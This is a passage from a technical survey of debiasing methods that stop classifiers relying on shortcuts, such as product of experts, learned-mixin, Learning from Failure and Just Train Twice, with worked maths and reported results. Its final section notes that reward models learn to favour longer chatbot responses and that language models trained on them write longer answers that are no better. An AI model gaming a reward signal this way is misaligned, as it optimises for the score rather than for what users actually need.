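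All these figures are for the model that did best on the test data, and a developer could not identify that model in advance. Teney and colleagues report them to show what a perfect choice of model would achieve. To check that the chosen model hadn't just been lucky on one test set, they took the one that did best on art paintings in PACS and tested it on a separate collection of photographs. Its AUC there was 79.7%, compared with 74.6% for the best model trained without the penalty.

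Someone has to choose a model from the collection because the penalty only encourages the models to differ, so one that uses the background satisfies it as well as one that uses the bird. The developer could choose using a small set of out-of-distribution examples, or by looking at which parts of the picture each model responds to and applying knowledge of the task. This takes less labelling than annotating the whole training set, but it still requires the same kind of information.

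Choosing a model by its accuracy on ordinary validation data may even mean missing the most robust one. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) used the diversity penalty to train many classifiers on top of a fixed image network. Classifiers with higher in-distribution accuracy also did better out of distribution, but only up to a point. Beyond it, out-of-distribution accuracy fell as in-distribution accuracy rose, so the classifier with the best validation score was not the most robust.

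The collection may also contain no good model. Two models with different gradients could still rely on essentially the same feature, for example by responding to different patches of the same lake. Teney and colleagues warn that one model may mix core and spurious features if there are too few models, and that several models may each learn only part of the robust solution if there are too many. They found that using more than 64 models seemed to help, but they can't guarantee that any number is enough.

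## How can a known shortcut be modelled in training and discarded at test time?

The penalties described so far discourage a model from using a shortcut. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, give the shortcut to a second model instead. Their method has two stages:

1. Train a bias-only model that can capture the shortcut and little else.
2. Freeze the bias-only model and train the main model so that their combined prediction fits the labels.

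During training, the bias-only model already supplies the predictions that can be made from the shortcut, so the main model gains little by learning the shortcut too. At test time, the main model makes predictions alone.

For visual question answering, Clark and colleagues used a bias-only model whose input is just the type of question, such as "What color is". For language inference, they used a linear classifier given five measures of word overlap between the two sentences. For reading comprehension, where a model must find the answer to a question in a passage, they scored each sentence by how many of the question's words it contains, giving rarer words more weight.

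### Multiplying two predictions

The simplest way to combine the models is a product of experts, which multiplies their probabilities for each class and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the main model gives class c the probability p_c and the bias-only model gives it b_c, the combined probability is

p̂_c = p_c × b_c / Σₖ (p_k × b_k)

Suppose a hypothesis contains "not", and the bias-only model gives contradiction 80%, entailment 10% and neutral 10%. The main model, which reads both sentences, gives contradiction 20%, entailment 70% and neutral 10%. Their combined prediction is contradiction 67%, entailment 29% and neutral 4%. At test time, the main model predicts alone, and the answer changes to entailment.

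The product follows from Bayes' rule. Let s be the part of the input that contains the shortcut, and r the rest. Then

p(c | s, r) ∝ p(c | r) × p(s | c, r)

where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every class". Now assume that s and r are independent given the label, so that once you know the label, the rest of the input tells you nothing more about the shortcut. The last factor becomes p(s | c), and a second use of Bayes' rule gives

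p(c | s, r) ∝ p(c | r) × p(c | s) / p(c)

The bias-only model estimates p(c | s). If the product fits the labels, the main model is left with p(c | r), the prediction from everything except the shortcut. This is useful because you usually can't train a model on r directly. For example, deleting the words that two sentences share would also destroy their meaning.

Clark and colleagues leave out p(c), the overall frequency of each class. In some of their datasets the classes are equally common, and in visual question answering they don't want the main model to use answer frequency. On other datasets, leaving out p(c) could do harm, because the bias-only model would account for the class frequencies and the main model would not learn them. Their 2020 method keeps p(c) as a separate factor.

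### What happens to the gradient

If a bias-only model predicts (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) over three classes and the main model is still undecided, giving each class one third, the combined prediction equals the bias-only model's. With the usual loss, −log p̂, the gradient on the main model's logit for the true class is the combined probability of that class minus 1. The more negative this gradient is, the more strongly training raises the logit.

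| Situation | Gradient on the true class's logit |
|---|---|
| No bias-only model | 0.333 − 1 = −0.667 |
| Shortcut points to the true class | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 |
| Shortcut points to a wrong class | 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 |

The main model learns less from examples the shortcut gets right and more from those it gets wrong. If the shortcut is right 80% of the time, the gradient for the logit of the class it points to is −0.2 in 80% of cases and +0.8 in the other 20%, which averages to zero. Without the bias-only model, the average would be −0.467, and the main model would learn to follow the shortcut.

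He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, developed nearly the same method at the same time. They add the two models' logits, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. They also show that the combined loss is the ordinary loss plus a penalty. For an example with true class y, and leaving out a constant, it is

−log p_y + log Σₖ (b_k × p_k)

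The sum measures how much the two predictions overlap. With the bias-only prediction above, it is 0.33 for a main model that gives every class equal probability and 0.66 for one that copies the bias-only model. A main model that gives the right answer a probability of 1 reaches the lowest possible total loss even when the bias-only model agrees with it, which is not the case with the ReBias penalty.

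### The bias-only model's confidence matters

The average gradient above was zero only because the bias-only model was 80% confident and also right 80% of the time. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, point out that the best main model under this loss is proportional to

p(c | s, r) / b_c

Any error in the bias-only model's confidence therefore ends up in the main model. Suppose there are three classes, the shortcut is right 80% of the time, and the rest of the input is uninformative. The main model should then give each class 33%. If the bias-only model is 95% confident, the main model gives the shortcut's class only about 10%, so it has learned to predict against the shortcut. The main model gives that class 57% if the bias-only model is 60% confident, so it still relies partly on the shortcut.

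Xiong and colleagues found that the confidence of commonly used bias-only models was unreliable, and they corrected it before training the main model. They tested this on FEVER, a dataset in which models check claims against evidence and the wording of a claim often reveals the label. On a test set without this clue, accuracy was 56.5% with standard training, 62.0% with a product of experts and 65.9% with the corrected version. The correction also raised in-distribution accuracy from 84.0% to 87.1%, matching standard training. Results on images were inconsistent. Xiong and colleagues suggest that image labels are less ambiguous, which by their theory makes errors in confidence less harmful.

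### When the independence assumption fails

Clark and colleagues tested the independence assumption by adding artificial clues to MultiNLI. In 80% of the training examples, they started the hypothesis with a token that matched the label 90% of the time and ended it with "0". In the other 20%, the first token was random and the hypothesis ended with "1". The bias-only model received only the first token, while the main model also received the ending, which indicated whether that token was reliable.

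Overall, the first token matched the label about 79% of the time, so the bias-only model should be about 79% confident in the token's class, even when the hypothesis ends in "1" and the token is random. The main model can correct this by subtracting the expected bias from its own prediction. With no other evidence about the label, it would have to give the token's class a probability of only about 6% to cancel the bias exactly. This correction improves the combined prediction in training, but the main model also makes it at test time, when the bias-only model has been discarded and there is no bias to cancel. In the experiment, the main model gave the token's class an average probability of 22.5% when the hypothesis ended in "1", instead of the 33% that would be correct for a random token.

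To repair this, Clark and colleagues let the main model decide how far to trust the bias-only model on each example. In this version, called learned-mixin, the combined prediction is proportional to

p_c × b_c^g(x)

where g(x) is a non-negative number computed from the main model's last hidden layer. A value of 0 ignores the bias-only model, 1 gives the ordinary product, and larger values make the bias-only model more confident. In the experiment, g was almost exactly 0 when the first token was random and averaged 1.91 when it was reliable. The main model then gave the random token's class 34.5%, close to the correct 33%. Accuracy on test data with random tokens was 63.2% with standard training, 71.9% with the product and 75.8% with the learned weight. Training on data without the artificial bias gave 78.9%.

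*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* still uses this idea, passing a hypothesis-only model's confidence through a weighting function that varies by example.

The learned weight g introduces a new way to fail, because the main model can learn the shortcut itself and set g to 0 everywhere. Clark and colleagues discourage this by penalising the entropy of the reweighted bias-only prediction. Entropy measures uncertainty, so it is highest when all classes are equally likely. A bias-only prediction of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) has an entropy of 1.10 after reweighting with g = 0, 0.64 with g = 1 and 0.16 with g = 2. In one reading comprehension experiment, the average g was 0.13 without the penalty and 5.16 with it.

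But the entropy penalty favours a larger g even when the bias-only model isn't accurate enough to justify it. If g is too large, the bias-only prediction becomes overconfident, and the main model may learn to lower the probability of the shortcut's answer, as in the 95% example above.

### Results on three tasks

Clark and colleagues evaluated these methods on datasets in which a known shortcut stops working at test time. VQA-CP rearranges a standard set of questions about pictures so that the most common answers differ between training and test. For "What sport" questions, the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Adversarial SQuAD adds to each passage a misleading sentence that shares many words with the question. For language inference, they used HANS, which tests whether a model relies on word overlap.

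They also tried simple reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by 1 − b_y, so that an example counts for less when the bias-only model gives its true class a high probability. The table gives F1 scores for SQuAD, which measure word overlap between the predicted and correct answers, and accuracy (%) for the rest. The HANS and MultiNLI results are for BERT.

| Method | VQA-CP | Adversarial SQuAD | Ordinary SQuAD | HANS | MultiNLI |
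|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 39.18 | 42.54 | 80.61 | 62.40 | 84.24 |
| Reweighting | 40.06 | 41.55 | 80.59 | 69.19 | 83.54 |
| Product of experts | 39.93 | 47.17 | 78.63 | 67.92 | 82.97 |
| Learned weight | 48.69 | 42.25 | 80.39 | 64.00 | 84.29 |
| Learned weight and entropy penalty | 52.05 | 51.84 | 75.94 | 66.15 | 83.97 |

The learned weight with the entropy penalty did best on VQA-CP and Adversarial SQuAD, but it lowered the score on ordinary SQuAD passages by almost five points. On HANS, plain reweighting beat all the combined models. Clark and colleagues noticed that HANS scores varied a lot between runs, so this ranking may not be reliable. When Xiong and colleagues ran each method five times, the product averaged 68.1% and a different form of reweighting 68.4%, with standard deviations of 3.4 and 1.2 points.

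That form of reweighting divides each example's loss by b_y. In the three-class example, this brings the average gradient towards the shortcut from −0.467 to exactly zero, while multiplying the loss by 1 − b_y brings it to −0.047. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) also lowers the loss on examples that the bias-only model gets right.

Reweighting works only if the bias-only model is more confident on some examples than on others. In another artificial dataset, Clark and colleagues added a token that almost always indicated a wrong label, so a model could rule out one of the three labels. The bias-only model gave the true class about 50% on nearly every example, so the weights were nearly equal. On test data with random tokens, reweighting reached 70.4% accuracy, barely above the 68.1% of standard training, while the product reached 77.3%.

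The best scores on VQA-CP and Adversarial SQuAD relied on information from the test sets. Clark and colleagues had no separate out-of-distribution data for tuning, so they used the test set to choose the strength of the entropy penalty. The chosen values ranged from 0.005 to 2.0 across datasets, so a good value is hard to guess in advance. On Adversarial SQuAD, they also improved the result by making the bias-only model ignore numbers and pronouns, because the misleading sentences never share those with the question. Without this knowledge of the test set, the score was 48.30 instead of 51.84.

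Without the entropy penalty, the learned weight needed no such tuning and still gained 9.5 points on VQA-CP. The weight also varied sensibly between questions. It was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?", since "no" is a likely answer to questions that begin with "Is this a", but 0 for "Is this a photo or painting?", since "no" can't be the answer.

### Training both models together

*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) also uses a question-only model for visual question answering, but trains it together with the main model. For each possible answer, the question-only model produces a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies the main model's score for that answer before the scores become probabilities. *RUBi* removes the question-only model after training.

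In the paper's illustration, most bananas in the training pictures are yellow. For a picture of a yellow banana, the question-only part raises the probability of "yellow" from 0.80 to 0.94, which lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06. For a green banana, it raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.20. The main model therefore learns more from the green banana, as it would with a product of experts.

RUBi raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 38.46% to 47.11%. On VQA v2, the standard dataset from which VQA-CP was made, accuracy fell from 63.10% to 61.16%. The VQA-CP gain came entirely from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.9% to 68.7%, and questions with numerical answers, where it rose from 12.8% to 20.3%. Accuracy on all other questions stayed at 43.2%.

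### Do the gains come from looking at the picture?

A model can do well on yes/no questions in VQA-CP without using the picture. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) note that answers common for a question type in training tend to be rare in the test, and vice versa. They built a guesser that doesn't use the picture and favours answers that were rare in training. It got 83.3% of the yes/no questions and 49.3% of the number questions right, but failed almost completely on the remaining questions. The learned-weight method with the entropy penalty scored 72.6% on yes/no questions and 31.1% on number questions.

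A main model that had learned to avoid the answers the shortcut favours would have the same advantage as the guesser. Results on VQA v2, where the test answers follow the same pattern as the training answers, fit this explanation. Adding the entropy penalty to the learned weight lowered accuracy there from 81.2% to 65.1% on yes/no questions, but barely changed it on questions that were neither yes/no nor numerical. On questions of this last type in VQA-CP, the method scored 47.0%, while a standard model trained by Teney and colleagues scored 44.0%. This smaller gain is better evidence that the model made more use of the picture.

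*Beyond Question-Based Biases* (2021) tested the methods on naturally occurring shortcuts in VQA v2. The study searched the training data for simple rules that usually give the right answer, such as answering "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket. It then collected more than 63,000 validation questions on which every applicable rule gives the wrong answer. On these questions, the learned weight with the entropy penalty improved accuracy by only 0.35 points, while overall accuracy fell by 2.37 points. RUBi lowered both by about 1.7 points. About 90% of the rules combine words in the question with objects in the picture, so a question-only model can't represent them. The main model can still lower its training loss by learning shortcuts that the bias-only model doesn't capture.

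### The cost of easy examples

A product of experts also weakens the training signal from examples that the shortcut solves, even though they could teach the main model something else. In the three-class example, the gradient on the true class shrinks from −0.667 to −0.2. Clark and colleagues say this effectively reduces the amount of training data. They argue that an ideal method would make the main model solve these examples without the shortcut, but they suspect this would require closer control over how the model reaches each answer.

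He et al. tested this method by adding a label's name to the start of each SNLI hypothesis. The name was correct for a chosen share of the training examples and random for the rest. When that share was 90%, standard models lost about 20 points of accuracy on test data with random names, while models trained with a hypothesis-only model lost at most about five. But if every training example contains the correct name, the bias-only model can predict all the labels perfectly. The gradient is then zero, and the main model learns nothing. A product of experts therefore needs some training examples where the shortcut fails, as many of the penalties do.

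The main model's drop in accuracy on ordinary data also depends on how much the bias-only model learns and what the main model can learn beyond it. On MultiNLI, He and colleagues used a bias-only model that receives the words in each sentence without their order. Its accuracy was 66.1%, so it had probably learned much more than shortcuts. When BERT was trained against it, accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI data fell only slightly, from 84.5% to 82.1%. The accuracy of a weaker main model, which compares individual words and also ignores their order, fell from 72.2% to 56.3%.

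Deleting the examples that the bias-only model got right was much worse, leaving BERT at 54.9%. *Guide the Learner* (2023) warns that relying on the bias-only model's output alone can lose useful examples, and its method also compares which words influence each model's predictions.

A higher test score doesn't prove that the method removed the intended shortcut. He and colleagues measured BERT's F1 score for recognising non-entailment on HANS pairs that contain the same words in a different order. The score rose from 7.8 to 70.9 when BERT was trained with a bias-only model designed around word overlap, and to 79.8 with a hypothesis-only model, which can't detect overlap. On pairs where the hypothesis is a continuous piece of the premise, training with the overlap model gave the higher score, 41.2 compared with 23.7. Some of the gain may therefore come from a general change in training, such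 as more weight on difficult examples.

### The shortcut can remain inside the model

The product of experts changes what the main model predicts, but the loss doesn't require the model's internal representations to lose the shortcut. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) tested whether they do by training a linear classifier, called a probe, to detect a shortcut feature in the representations of trained BERT models. One such feature is whether all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise.

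They measured how easily the probe learned to detect the feature with the sequential prediction method that Marty and colleagues used for codelength. Half the examples had the feature, so without any information from the representation, encoding each answer takes one bit. A compression score of 4 means the probe reduced this to a quarter of a bit on average. A higher score means the feature is easier to extract.

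On MultiNLI, the score for how easily word overlap could be extracted was 1.9 for BERT before training on the task and 3.2 after standard training. It ranged from 3.6 to 4.9 for models trained with various bias-only models and ways of combining them. On the HANS pairs where overlap is misleading, these same models had accuracies of 53% to 75%, compared with 39% for standard training. Strengthening one of the methods made overlap even easier to extract.

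Mendelson and Belinkov compared how much each method improved out-of-distribution accuracy with how easy the shortcut was to extract, across seven combinations of dataset and shortcut. The correlation was positive in six cases, from 0.29 to 0.76, and negative for negation words in MultiNLI. Each correlation rests on only six to eight models, so the individual figures are uncertain. On SNLI, two methods were exceptions because they improved accuracy on misleading pairs without making overlap easier to extract.

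One possible explanation is that a model must detect word overlap to avoid being misled by it, just as the main model in Clark and colleagues' artificial dataset had to read the first token to cancel its effect. Mendelson and Belinkov add that easier extraction is not necessarily bad, since information such as negation can help a model generalise. But easier extraction matters if someone reuses the representation for another task, because a new output layer trained on biased data could easily pick up the shortcut again. It also matters for social biases, where the goal may be to remove information about a person's gender or ethnicity altogether.

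## Can an unknown shortcut be modelled and discarded?

A product of experts needs a bias-only model, and a developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't build one by hand. Training could produce one instead, but inputs and labels alone can't show which features are spurious. This approach therefore needs an extra assumption, usually that the shortcut is easier to learn than the core feature. Some methods measure ease by the size of network needed to learn a pattern, and others by which examples a network fits first.

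### Mixed capacity ensembles

In their 2020 method, mixed capacity ensembles, Clark and colleagues train a small model and a large model together. For each class c, the combined prediction is proportional to

h_c × l_c × p_c

where h_c comes from the large model, l_c from the small model, and p_c is the share of training examples in that class. Training minimises

loss of the combined prediction + 0.2 × loss of the small model's own prediction

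Either model could learn a simple pattern, such as answering "green" to questions about the colour of grass. The extra loss favours putting this pattern in the small model, because that lowers both terms. The large model can represent more complex patterns, and it alone makes the predictions at test time.

The extra loss doesn't stop the large model from learning the shortcut too. Clark and colleagues therefore try to make the two models' outputs independent given the label. They do this by changing how they compute the predictions for each batch of training examples:

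1. Each model gives every example a list of scores, one per class.
2. For each model separately, a solver fits a small linear classifier that predicts the batch's labels from that model's scores.
3. The two classifiers' predictions go into the product above, which gives the loss.
4. Gradient descent adjusts both models, allowing for the way that new scores would change the fitted classifiers.

If both models contain the same information, their product counts it twice. Suppose there are two equally common classes and both models have learned only a shortcut that is right 80% of the time. Each fitted classifier is 80% confident, but their product is 94% confident. The combined loss is 0.62, compared with 0.50 if only one model contains the shortcut, so removing it from one of them lowers the combined loss. Removing it from the small model would also raise that model's own loss from 0.50 to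 0.69, which adds 0.04 to the total after multiplying by 0.2. Removing it from the large model avoids this increase and therefore gives a lower total loss.

Fitting the classifiers requires labels and batches of at least 256 examples in which every class is well represented. Labels are missing at test time, so Clark and colleagues fit the final classifiers in advance on a large sample of the training data. The method roughly doubled the training time of an image network and added about 30% for larger language and vision models.

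For visual question answering, Clark and colleagues also tested their partial fix for preserving legitimate simple patterns, such as answering "How many" questions with a number. They used the small model to remove very unlikely answers before the large model chose one, and set the threshold so that this would remove the correct answer less than 0.1% of the time on in-distribution data.

### How well the small model isolates the shortcut

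Clark and colleagues tested the method on several datasets with known shortcuts, without specifying the shortcuts in advance. In a dataset of handwritten digits, the background colour matched the label in 90% of the training pictures and was random in the test pictures. Another dataset contained photographs of six kinds of animal. Its test photographs were ones that a classifier limited to small patches of the image nearly always got wrong, which suggests that their backgrounds were misleading.

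| Out-of-distribution test | Standard training | Mixed capacity ensemble | Hand-built bias-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 67.76% | 81.21% | 84.59% |
| VQA-CP | 57.65% | 68.44% | 70.32% |
| HANS | 61.04% | 64.43% | 67.92% |
| ImageNet animals | 78.42% | 80.01% | 87.71% |

Some of the gain on VQA-CP comes from letting the small model rule out answers, since accuracy without this step was 66.10%. The independence step mattered more: accuracy was 59.10% without it and 37.32% without either step. The large model had apparently relied so much on the small one that it did badly alone.

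On the animal photographs, the independence step slightly lowered accuracy, which was 80.97% without it. Clark and colleagues think this is because the network classified nearly all its training pictures correctly, which makes the fitted classifiers degenerate.

The large gap between the last two columns for these photographs probably exaggerates how much the method missed, because the hand-built model averages the same patch classifiers that were used to select the test pictures. A main model trained against the hand-built one scored 87.71% on those pictures but only 78.38% on the full test set, where standard training reached 90.70%. The main model had probably learned to predict the opposite of what the patches suggest, which helps only when the patches are misleading.

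The results also depend on the small model. For the animals, it was a branch that left the large network after its first block of layers. Branching after the second block gave weaker gains, and branching after the third made results worse than standard training. When both models had the same capacity, accuracy was often lower than with standard training, because the model meant to learn the shortcut had also learned complex patterns. A developer without out-of-distribution data would have trouble finding the right size. Clark and colleagues also used out-of-distribution data to choose the weight of 0.2, although the same value worked across all their tasks.

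### Training a very small model first

When Clark and colleagues trained their small model alone and froze it, it learned too much, and the large model's accuracy sometimes fell close to chance. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, made this simpler procedure work by using a much weaker small model. They trained TinyBERT, a language model with 4 million parameters, on MultiNLI, froze it, and then trained BERT, which has 110 million, in a product of experts with it. TinyBERT was right on 67% of ordinary MultiNLI examples, compared with 84% for BERT. Clark and colleagues had deliberately chosen small models that do well alone. Their small model for animal photographs was about 81% accurate, compared with about 91% for the full network.

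To see what the weak model had learned, Sanh and colleagues sorted 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. It had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, and nearly all of those had a negation in the hypothesis. It had predicted entailment for 51%, mostly when the two sentences shared at least five words. The model had therefore learned both of the well-known shortcuts by itself. It may have learned others, since words such as "dull" and "boring" also seemed to lead it to predict contradiction.

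Training against this model raised BERT's accuracy on the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading from 26.7% to 56.4%. Accuracy on the pairs where overlap gives the right answer fell from 98.1% to 81.1%, so average accuracy on HANS rose by only about six points. Accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI data fell from 84.5% to 81.4%. Adding the ordinary loss back limited that fall to about one point, but it also reduced accuracy on the misleading pairs from 56.4% to 41.4%.

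The method assumes that the weak model can't learn the core feature. If the task is simple enough for a model with 4 million parameters, the frozen model will solve most examples using the core feature, and the main model will have little left to learn. Like any product of experts, the method also needs examples where the shortcut fails. Sanh and colleagues gave 20,000 training examples a prefix that usually revealed the label. The product of experts held up better than standard training when most of the prefixes were correct, but its accuracy also dropped as the share of correct prefixes approached 100%.

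### Learning from failure

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) identify shortcuts by how early a network learns them. They trained networks on handwritten digits, with each digit appearing in its own colour 99% of the time. A network trained to name the digit was right on 50.3% of test pictures with unrelated colours, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without the correlation. A network trained to name the colour was right 99.97% of the time. The correlation between colour and digit is the same in both tasks, so it does harm only when the spurious feature is easier to learn.

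The harmful case could also be recognised from the losses during training. The loss on typical pictures quickly fell to near zero, while the loss on exceptions, such as a digit in an unusual colour, rose at first and fell only later.

Learning from failure uses this difference by training two networks side by side. One is deliberately biased, with the loss

(1 − p^q) / q

where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a number between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, the multiplier is 0.93 for an example with p = 0.9 and 0.20 for one with p = 0.1. The biased network therefore learns mostly from examples it already gets right, which strengthens whatever pattern it found first.

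The main network uses the ordinary loss, but each example has the weight

biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + main network's loss)

If the biased network gives the correct label of an exception a probability of 5% and the main network gives it 50%, the exception's weight is 0.81. For a typical example, where the biased network gives the correct label 99% and the main network gives it 80%, the weight is 0.04.

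On the coloured digits, this raised test accuracy from 50.3% to 74.0%. When the biased network was trained with the ordinary loss instead, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than standard training, because that network had also partly learned the digits' shapes. On the biased action recognition dataset (BAR), a set of activity photographs that Teney and colleagues also used, accuracy rose from 51.9% to 63.0%.

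Nam and colleagues say a developer needs to know only whether the shortcut is learned before the core feature. But if the core feature is easier to learn, the method gives more weight to the wrong examples. This happened on MCOLOR, where colour was the core feature and the method did worse than standard training.

The biased network can also rely too little on the shortcut. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) finds that even when exceptions make up 1% of the data, they interfere with learning the shortcut, so some of them get low weights. Its remedy is to use several previously trained biased models to detect likely exceptions and keep them out of the biased network's training data.

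### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a simpler procedure with no special loss:

1. Train a standard model for a limited number of passes through the data, and collect the training examples it gets wrong.
2. Train a new model on a dataset that repeats each of those examples many times and includes every other example once.

The method assumes that the first model learns the shortcut before it memorises the exceptions, so its errors are mostly exceptions. If that model trains for too long, there are no errors left to collect. On the waterbird pictures, 40 to 60 passes through the training data worked well, and worst-group accuracy was lower with fewer or more passes.

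With good settings, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on the waterbird pictures and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. A method that minimises the worst group's loss, using group labels for every training picture, reached 91.4% on the waterbird pictures and 88.9% on CelebA.

Liu and colleagues used the true groups to check which waterbird pictures the first model got wrong. It misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land (49 of 56), but these made up only 19.1% of its roughly 257 errors. Some of the other errors were waterbirds on water, where the background agrees with the label. Repeating these pictures also helped, because removing them from the list lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because waterbirds are rare in the training set, so the method also corrects an imbalance between the labels.

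Replacing each error with a random picture from the same group barely changed the result. The method therefore seems to work by changing how much each group counts, and it doesn't need to find particularly informative pictures.

The developer still needs to know the shortcut to choose the settings. Liu and colleagues chose the number of passes and repetitions by worst-group accuracy on validation pictures with group labels. When they used average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on the waterbird pictures and 40.6% on CelebA. Under the same conditions, learning from failure reached only 44.1% and 24.4%. A small labelled set can be enough. With 119 labelled validation pictures, worst-group accuracy on the waterbirds was 86.9%, but with half as many it was 76.0%.

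### Mislabelled and unusual examples

*Learning from Failure* and *Just Train Twice* both treat hard examples as exceptions to a shortcut, but an example can also be hard because its label is wrong. If 2% of the labels in the waterbird training set were wrong, about 96 pictures would be mislabelled, compared with 56 pictures of waterbirds on land. The first model would get most of the mislabelled pictures wrong, and the second would train on them repeatedly. *SelecMix* (2022) notes that mislabelled examples are difficult to tell apart from real exceptions.

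In experiments, wrong labels have made debiasing methods fail. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) assigned random labels to 1% of a set of coloured digits. The Learning from Failure method collapsed after a few steps of training and never recovered, while the other methods compared had no trouble. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022) found that as the share of wrong labels grew, all but one of the methods it tested did worse than standard training. The exception ranked examples by the entropy of a model's prediction, which doesn't depend on the given label.

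Rare examples with correct labels cause a milder problem. A waterbird seen from behind may be hard to recognise on any background. If Just Train Twice repeated each of the 257 errors 50 times, they would make up about 74% of the new training set, although four fifths of them are not waterbirds on land. The new model would learn mainly from pictures that are unusual for various reasons. This may partly explain why average accuracy on the waterbird pictures fell from 97.3% to 93.3%.

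### Looking for groups inside a trained network

Newer methods try to find the exceptions after training has finished, when a network may have no errors left. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applies a fixed perturbation to each training input and checks whether the prediction changes. Predictions for typical examples tend to stay the same because those examples share a general rule, while predictions for exceptions that the network has memorised one by one change more easily. This test removes the need to choose when to stop the first model. Training on data rebalanced using the test raised worst-group accuracy on the waterbird pictures from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using the true groups. The test would probably also flag mislabelled examples, because a network has to memorise those one by one too.

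Other methods examine the network's internal representations. Le and colleagues found that a network trained to recognise hair colour also grouped faces by gender, age and whether they had a beard. Their method finds such clusters and trains a mask that switches off some of the network's weights, which pulls examples of the same class together and breaks up the clusters. The method needs no group labels, but it assumes that the clusters reflect spurious features.

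Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, look for examples that lie closer to the average representation of another class than to that of their own. In their simplified model with two classes, the core feature has strength 1 and the spurious feature has strength B and matches the label with probability ρ. Exceptions to the shortcut end up on the wrong side when

(2ρ − 1) × B² > 1

A spurious feature that matches the label 95% of the time needs to be only slightly stronger than the core feature to be detected, with B above 1.05. If it matches 60% of the time, B must exceed 2.24, so weaker correlations can go undetected, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

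They also object to assuming that simple features are spurious, because the assumption fails if you swap the task, as with MCOLOR. They tested their own method by swapping the features in CelebA, so that the network predicted gender and hair colour became the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 92.4%, though average accuracy fell from 98.6% to 95.8%. This is encouraging, but the method still assumes that the spurious feature dominates the representation. If the core feature dominates instead, an example on the wrong side may be mislabelled.

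### Using a second set of data

Another way to identify the shortcut is to compare two datasets in which its strength differs. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, train a classifier to guess the spurious feature's value s, without any labels for it. Their method, GIC, minimises

H(y, s) − γ × KL(P_train(y | s) ‖ P_comparison(y | s))

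The first term is small when s predicts the label y well in the training data. KL measures how much the relation between s and y differs between the training data and the comparison data, and γ sets its weight. Suppose the background matches the bird 95% of the time in training and 50% in the comparison data. KL is then 0.49 for the background but zero for the type of bird, so the KL term rewards the classifier for following the background.

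Combined with a method that blends pairs of images, GIC reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.4% on CelebA, compared with 81.5% for Just Train Twice. Most of GIC's grouping mistakes put women with short hair in the male group. Han and Zou still used group labels in the validation data to decide when to stop training.

The comparison data serve as a second environment. If the background were equally reliable in both datasets, KL would be zero for the background too, and GIC would reduce to grouping examples by a standard model's predictions. Han and Zou suggest that a developer without other data can build a comparison set by resampling the training data according to a standard model's errors, but this again assumes that those errors reveal the shortcut.

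*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) uses held-out data to search a trained network for features that lead it to give different classes the same label. If the network labels both a waterbird and a landbird as "waterbird", for example, the two pictures may share a water background. It finds a few directions in the network's representation that are enough to produce such predictions. It then retrains the last layer to classify the held-out examples correctly while making those directions poor predictors of the label.

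On CelebA, ShortcutProbe raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 83.4% without using group labels, even to choose its settings. Retraining the last layer on the same held-out data with ordinary class labels gave 72.2%. On the waterbird pictures, ShortcutProbe scored 90.8% and ordinary retraining scored 90.3%, so nearly all the gain there came from retraining on held-out data. ShortcutProbe still helped when Zheng and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones, which also suggests that finding the shortcut explains only part of the improvement. The method could also discourage a useful feature, because two birds may look alike for reasons unrelated to the background.

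*UNMASK* (2026) describes candidate shortcuts in text as logical expressions, tests whether they causally affect a classifier's predictions, and uses them to build balanced groups. A developer can read an expression and reject it if it describes something the model needs, such as a negation.

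## Does the method carry over to large language models?

In the methods described so far, a second classifier learns the shortcut, and the developer discards that classifier after training. This approach suits large language models poorly because they write text instead of choosing among a few labels, and because developers usually adapt an existing model instead of training a new one. Other removable components can absorb the shortcut instead: an extra output on a reward model, a sentence in the training prompt or a small set of added weights.

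### Reward models that favour long answers

Many chatbots learn from human preferences in two steps. People compare two responses to the same request, and a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score r. The language model then learns, by reinforcement learning, to write responses that score highly. The reward model's loss for one comparison is

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

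People tend to prefer longer responses, so a reward model can learn to give longer responses higher scores. A language model trained on those scores then writes longer responses that are no better.

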